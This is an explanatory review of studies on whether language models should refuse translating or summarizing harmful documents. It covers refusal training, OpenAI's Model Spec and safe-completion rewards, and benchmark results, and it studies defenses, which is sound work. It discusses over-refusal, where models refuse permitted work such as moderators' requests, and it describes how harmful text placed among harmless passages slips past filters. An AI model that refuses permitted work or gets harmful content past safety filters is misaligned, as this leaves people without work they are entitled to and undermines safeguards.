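Fu and colleagues used stock refusal phrases both to score these tests and to select the training refusals, so the models were trained on the same phrases that counted as refusals in the tests. If a model declined in its own words before training and in stock phrases afterward, the scoring would record a change from processing the document to refusing it, even though the model declined both times. This probably explains only a small part of the changes, given how large they are.

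The weakness matters more for the harmless documents, because the paper counts any reply that isn't a refusal as useful. A summary that invents facts, a translation that stops halfway and a reply of one random word would all count as successes. Training can produce such replies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice science questions, and some of the models then answered safety questions with single letters. Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to detect unsafe text, wrongly flagged many of those letters as unsafe, so automatic judges have trouble with such output too. Fu and colleagues' models are less likely to fail this way because Alpaca's answers are mostly ordinary prose, but Fu and colleagues report no measure of quality that would rule it out.

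Measuring the quality of the summaries would not have been hard. CNN/DailyMail articles come with short human-written highlights, which researchers routinely use to score summaries. Bianchi and colleagues used automatic judges to compare the quality of answers before and after safety training, and two of them also compared answers by hand without knowing which model had written each one. Without a similar test, the 96% for news summaries shows only that Llama 2 rarely refused. Its summaries may have become better or worse.

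For harmful documents, the process rate also counts every failure equally, however serious. A full Chinese translation of a break-in guide and the one-word label "negative" each count as one processed document, although the label wouldn't help a burglar. Fraser and colleagues found a similar spread when they asked two trained models for insults to use on a relative at dinner. Their automatic judge marked both answers as fulfilling the request, but on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, one scored 0.04 and the other 0.90. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that, during training, a small Llama model complied with more harmful requests while Llama Guard rated fewer of its answers harmful.

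## Deciding whether refusal is the right response, and how newer models behave

Fu and colleagues assume that a model should refuse any benign task on a harmful document, so they count every harmful document it processes as a failure. They don't argue for this assumption, and there are good reasons for and against it.

### The case for refusing and the case against

One argument for refusing is that it can keep harmful text from people who don't yet have it or can't use it. Chu and colleagues give the example of an English text on ways to bully people, which could spread to French-speaking communities if translated into French. A summary can also make a long, rambling manual easier to use by turning it into a short list of steps.

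Human professionals also turn down some work. Chu and colleagues report that the ethics code of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as texts on weapon production. They also cite a case in which a US court convicted a man of supporting Al Qaeda after he had, among other things, translated extremist books and videos. But a human translator usually knows the client and can ask what the translation is for, while a model often has only the text and a one-line instruction.

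However, the user already has the document, so a refusal keeps nothing secret from them. Many people who need help with harmful text are trying to limit the harm. A moderator may have to judge a post in a foreign language, a researcher may have hundreds of extremist pamphlets to sort, and a journalist may need to know what a leaked manual contains. Refusing all of them hinders a burglar with a burglary guide very little, since the burglar can just read it.

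Translating a harmful document may give a reader access to the whole text, while restoring its capital letters adds almost nothing. A single refusal rule for all five tasks in Cross-Task Defense (2024) is therefore hard to justify.

### OpenAI's rule for text that the user supplies

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version), a public description of how its models should behave, takes nearly the opposite position. Under it, a model "should comply with limited requests to transform or analyze content" that the user has provided directly, even if it would normally have to refuse to produce that output. Examples include translating, paraphrasing, summarizing, classifying and improving grammar.

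This permission covers restricted content, such as detailed instructions for dangerous or illegal acts and private personal data, and sensitive content, meaning erotica and gore. It does not cover prohibited content, which consists only of sexual content involving minors. A model must never produce that, even when transforming the user's own text. The February 2025 version already allowed transformations of restricted but not prohibited content, as the blogger thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to this rule in the document's December 2025 and August 2026 updates, though the notes for both mention small edits without describing them.

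The permission has limits. The model may use only material from the user's text, so it should not fill in missing parts, refine dangerous details or correct instructions meant for a harmful activity. It may not fetch a restricted document from a link or title. It should also refuse when the user reveals an illegal purpose. A model following these rules would summarize the break-in guide for someone who only pastes it in, but not for someone who adds that they plan to use it tonight. It should never decide whether to refuse by asking about the user's intent, so it cannot tell moderators from burglars that way.

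OpenAI argues that transforming a text adds little risk when the user already has it, that ordinary software can do many of the same jobs, and that moderation and annotation are legitimate uses. The first argument is strong when the user is the only reader. It is weaker when the user plans to publish a translation, though this concern is partly answered by the fact that anyone can use a translation program. OpenAI lists encoding, formatting, spell-checking and translation as jobs for ordinary software, but not summarization, where a capable model probably adds more. OpenAI leaves further precautions, such as monitoring for unusual activity, to systems outside the model, because the model often lacks the context to detect misuse.

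### Judging the answer instead of the request

A developer who wants more caution than this still has options between full compliance and refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI's older safety training taught models to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. One such model, o3, gave detailed figures for igniting a fireworks material from a distance when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when a blunter prompt asked for the same information.

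Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each answer is the product of two scores between 0 and 1:

$$r_i=h_i\cdot s_i$$

The safety score *s*ᵢ measures how well the answer follows a written content policy, and *h*ᵢ measures how helpful it is. An answer that severely violates the policy has a safety score of 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. An answer can help directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. The trained Llama 2's reply to the break-in guide, which included advice on protecting one's own property, would probably score higher than a bare apology.

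Suppose a user asks for a summary of a harmful manual, and the policy treats any detailed instructions as unsafe. To illustrate with invented scores, a summary that keeps the working steps might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A bare refusal might score 0.2 and 1, for a reward of 0.2. An overview that describes the manual's subject and structure but omits the steps might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training would therefore favor the overview, which is enough for many moderators and journalists.

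The result depends on the policy, though. If the policy exempts text that the user supplied, as the Model Spec does, the detailed summary also has a safety score of 1 and scores highest overall, at 0.9. Safe-completion training does not settle whether the exemption is wise. It also helps less with translation, because a faithful translation has to include the steps, and a model that gives only the gist is doing a different task.

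Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT to compare two versions of a model that were meant to differ only in their safety training. The safe-completion version gave safer answers to requests that could have been either legitimate or harmful, and was about as safe as the other version on openly malicious requests. OpenAI was testing its own method on general safety prompts, so the results are only indirect evidence about harmful documents. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more conservative approach, which keeps the existing line between answering and refusing but adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals.

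### How newer models treat harmful documents

Chu and colleagues tested nine models on harmful text in benign tasks. They had an uncensored model write 2,500 answers to harmful questions and kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. The texts average about 311 tokens and fall into ten categories covering harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Two people checked 400 of the texts and judged them all harmful.

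Each model performed nine tasks on every text, producing 12,213 answers. The same classifier marked each answer as harmful or harmless. It agreed with human labels on about 81% of the 600 answers that people also labeled, so small differences between models are unreliable.

GPT-5.2 had an average harmful-response rate of 0.355, which means that the classifier flagged 35.5% of its answers. The rate was 0.389 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.438 for Qwen3 and 0.217 for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3 had the lowest, at 0.043. (The study also reports that Llama 3 gave 0.178 harmful answers per text over nine tasks, which would make the rate 0.020.) The rates also varied widely between tasks:

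| Task | Main source of the material | Average harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | User's text | 0.512 |
| Summarization | User's text | 0.400 |
| Polishing | User's text | 0.319 |
| Explanation | Both | 0.352 |
| Story writing | Both | 0.325 |
| Extension | Both | 0.268 |
| Dissemination | Model's knowledge | 0.145 |
| Style writing | Model's knowledge | 0.095 |
| Topic writing | Model's knowledge | 0.071 |

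These figures are out of date. By November 24, 2026, OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.2 several times and was recommending the GPT-6.2 family to developers in its *Changelog*. GPT-5.2 had a higher rate than GPT-4 Turbo, so later models do not necessarily refuse more.

A high rate is a failure only if the model should have refused. OpenAI's Model Spec permits tasks like translation, summarization and polishing, so GPT-5.2 is mostly doing what OpenAI intends when it translates a harmful text. But the extension task asks the model to add to the text, and the Model Spec forbids adding new disallowed content. The classifier flagged 35.4% of GPT-5.2's extensions. Some of these may only have repeated the user's words, but GPT-5.2's extensions drew less on the supplied text than those of any other model tested. This result is worrying even under OpenAI's more permissive standard.

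The type of content matters as well. Gemini 3 Pro gave an average of 0.6 flagged answers out of nine for each text with instructions for self-harm, and 7.2 for each graphic description of violence. Many people would object much more to help with the instructions than to a translation of the description, but both count equally in the average.

### The weakest task depends on the test

Jan and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the COLING conference in January 2025 as *Multitask-Bench*, also found weak protection on translation. They gave their three models 205 harmful prompts for writing, coding, translation and classification. GPT-4o served as the judge of whether a model had answered, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on at least 92% of the answers. These are the percentages of harmful prompts that each model answered before further training:

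| Model | Writing | Coding | Translation | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 12.0 | 91.8 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0 | 8.0 | 14.3 | 23.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 39.2 | 29.4 | 80.4 |

Only GPT-4o-mini did worst on translation; the other two models did worst on classification. The figures are rough because each task had about 50 prompts, but the largest gaps are far too wide to be due to chance.

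In 2023, by contrast, Fu and colleagues found translation the best-protected task and summarization the worst. The choice of models may explain part of the difference from Chu's results, since Fu's ranking comes from Llama 2 chat models, while Chu's table averages nine models, only one of which is Llama 2. The target language does not explain it, because both studies asked for translations into Chinese.

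The documents also differ. Fu's texts were long answers to requests such as how to break into a building. Chu's were much shorter, and only one of their ten categories, self-harm instructions, is instructional by definition. Jan's sources include two collections of short hateful or stereotyped statements.

The scoring method may matter most. Fu's phrase check counts a sober summary of a violent text as processed, but Chu's method can score the same summary as harmless. A faithful translation keeps the violent language, so Chu's classifier is more likely to flag it. Chu's method therefore makes translation look worse relative to summarization than Fu's does.

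To follow the advice to train on the weakest task first, developers therefore need to measure which task is weakest on their own model, using the documents and the definition of failure that matter for its users. A developer who relied on the 2023 ranking would have started with summarization and might have left GPT-4o-mini's translation gap for later. Training on several tasks together avoids having to guess which one is weakest.

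Jan and colleagues provide some evidence for doing so. They trained each model on 1,000 harmless examples of one task, then repeated the training with 200 of Bianchi's refusals added. The refusals helped more than their negative verdict implies. In 22 of 24 comparisons across three models and four kinds of training, models trained with the refusals answered a smaller share of harmful translation or classification prompts, although many rates stayed high. GPT-4o-mini trained on summarization still answered 61.2% of harmful translation prompts with the refusals added, down from 93.9% without them.

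With 200 examples from a new collection covering all four tasks, that figure fell to 4.1%. Llama 3.1 trained on translation still answered 35% of harmful translation prompts, down from 98% without the new examples. Adding the examples usually lowered the share of harmless prompts answered by four percentage points or less. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose share fell by about 12 points after training on summarization or translation. Because the new safety data covered every task in the test, the result does not show whether such refusals carry over to a task left out of training.

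### Choosing between training, an instruction and a filter

Refusal training changes the model itself, so it works without an extra step for each request, and a user can't turn it off with a single setting. But it requires the ability to train the model, and the 2024 results show that it can badly damage ordinary use. It is also poorly suited to a service with mixed users, because the model will refuse moderators as well as burglars.

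Telling a model to check the document first requires no extra training. Chu and colleagues tried this with six older models, asking them to translate 94 hateful texts, and people judged the answers. Without the instruction, GPT-3.5 Turbo had translated all 94. With it, the model gave harmful answers for 27.7% of the texts, and each of the other five models did so for less than 5%. These models could evidently recognize hateful text but often did not act on that recognition unless told to check.

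The drop is large, but the test covered one task and one kind of harm. It also included no harmless documents, so it could not detect whether the instruction makes models refuse those too. A model told to look for danger may well start refusing news reports about terrorism. The instruction also has to come from the developer, since a user who wants a harmful text translated has no reason to add it. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to skip the check raised its rate by 23 percentage points, so conflicting instructions from a user could weaken the protection.

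A separate filter can screen text before it reaches the model. Developers can update it without retraining the model and set it differently for different customers. However, it can miss harmful text surrounded by harmless text. Chu and colleagues placed each hateful text second among four passages, with harmless news text in the other three. When Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter, screened the hateful texts alone, no harmful translation got through. When it screened the mixed documents, GPT-5.2 produced harmful translations for 75.5% of them. Splitting each document into chunks of at most 300 words and screening each chunk cut this to 3.2%.

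OpenAI's moderation classifier did better, with 5.3% on whole mixed documents and 1.1% on chunks. But Chu and colleagues had used that classifier to select the harmful texts, so it was certain to recognize them when they appeared alone and had an advantage in the mixed test too. In Jan and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's moderation system cut GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful translations from 91.8% to 28.6%, but its rate for classification only from 51.8% to 48.2%.

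Models themselves also refuse less often when harmful text makes up a small part of a document. When Chu and colleagues reduced the hateful share of a document of about 1,000 tokens from 100% to 10%, the rate of harmful translations rose by 29 percentage points for Llama 3 and 49 for Gemma. Fu's refusal examples used answers to harmful requests, which are poor training for finding one dangerous passage in a long report. Developers who use refusal training should include documents that mix harmful and harmless text, and screening long documents in chunks is worth the modest extra computation.

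None of these methods can detect why someone wants a summary. A company that sells software to moderators could leave ordinary text tasks such as summarization unrestricted and control who can use the software. The operator of a public chatbot knows less about its users, so it has more reason to screen documents in chunks and have the chatbot give an overview of a dangerous manual instead of its steps.
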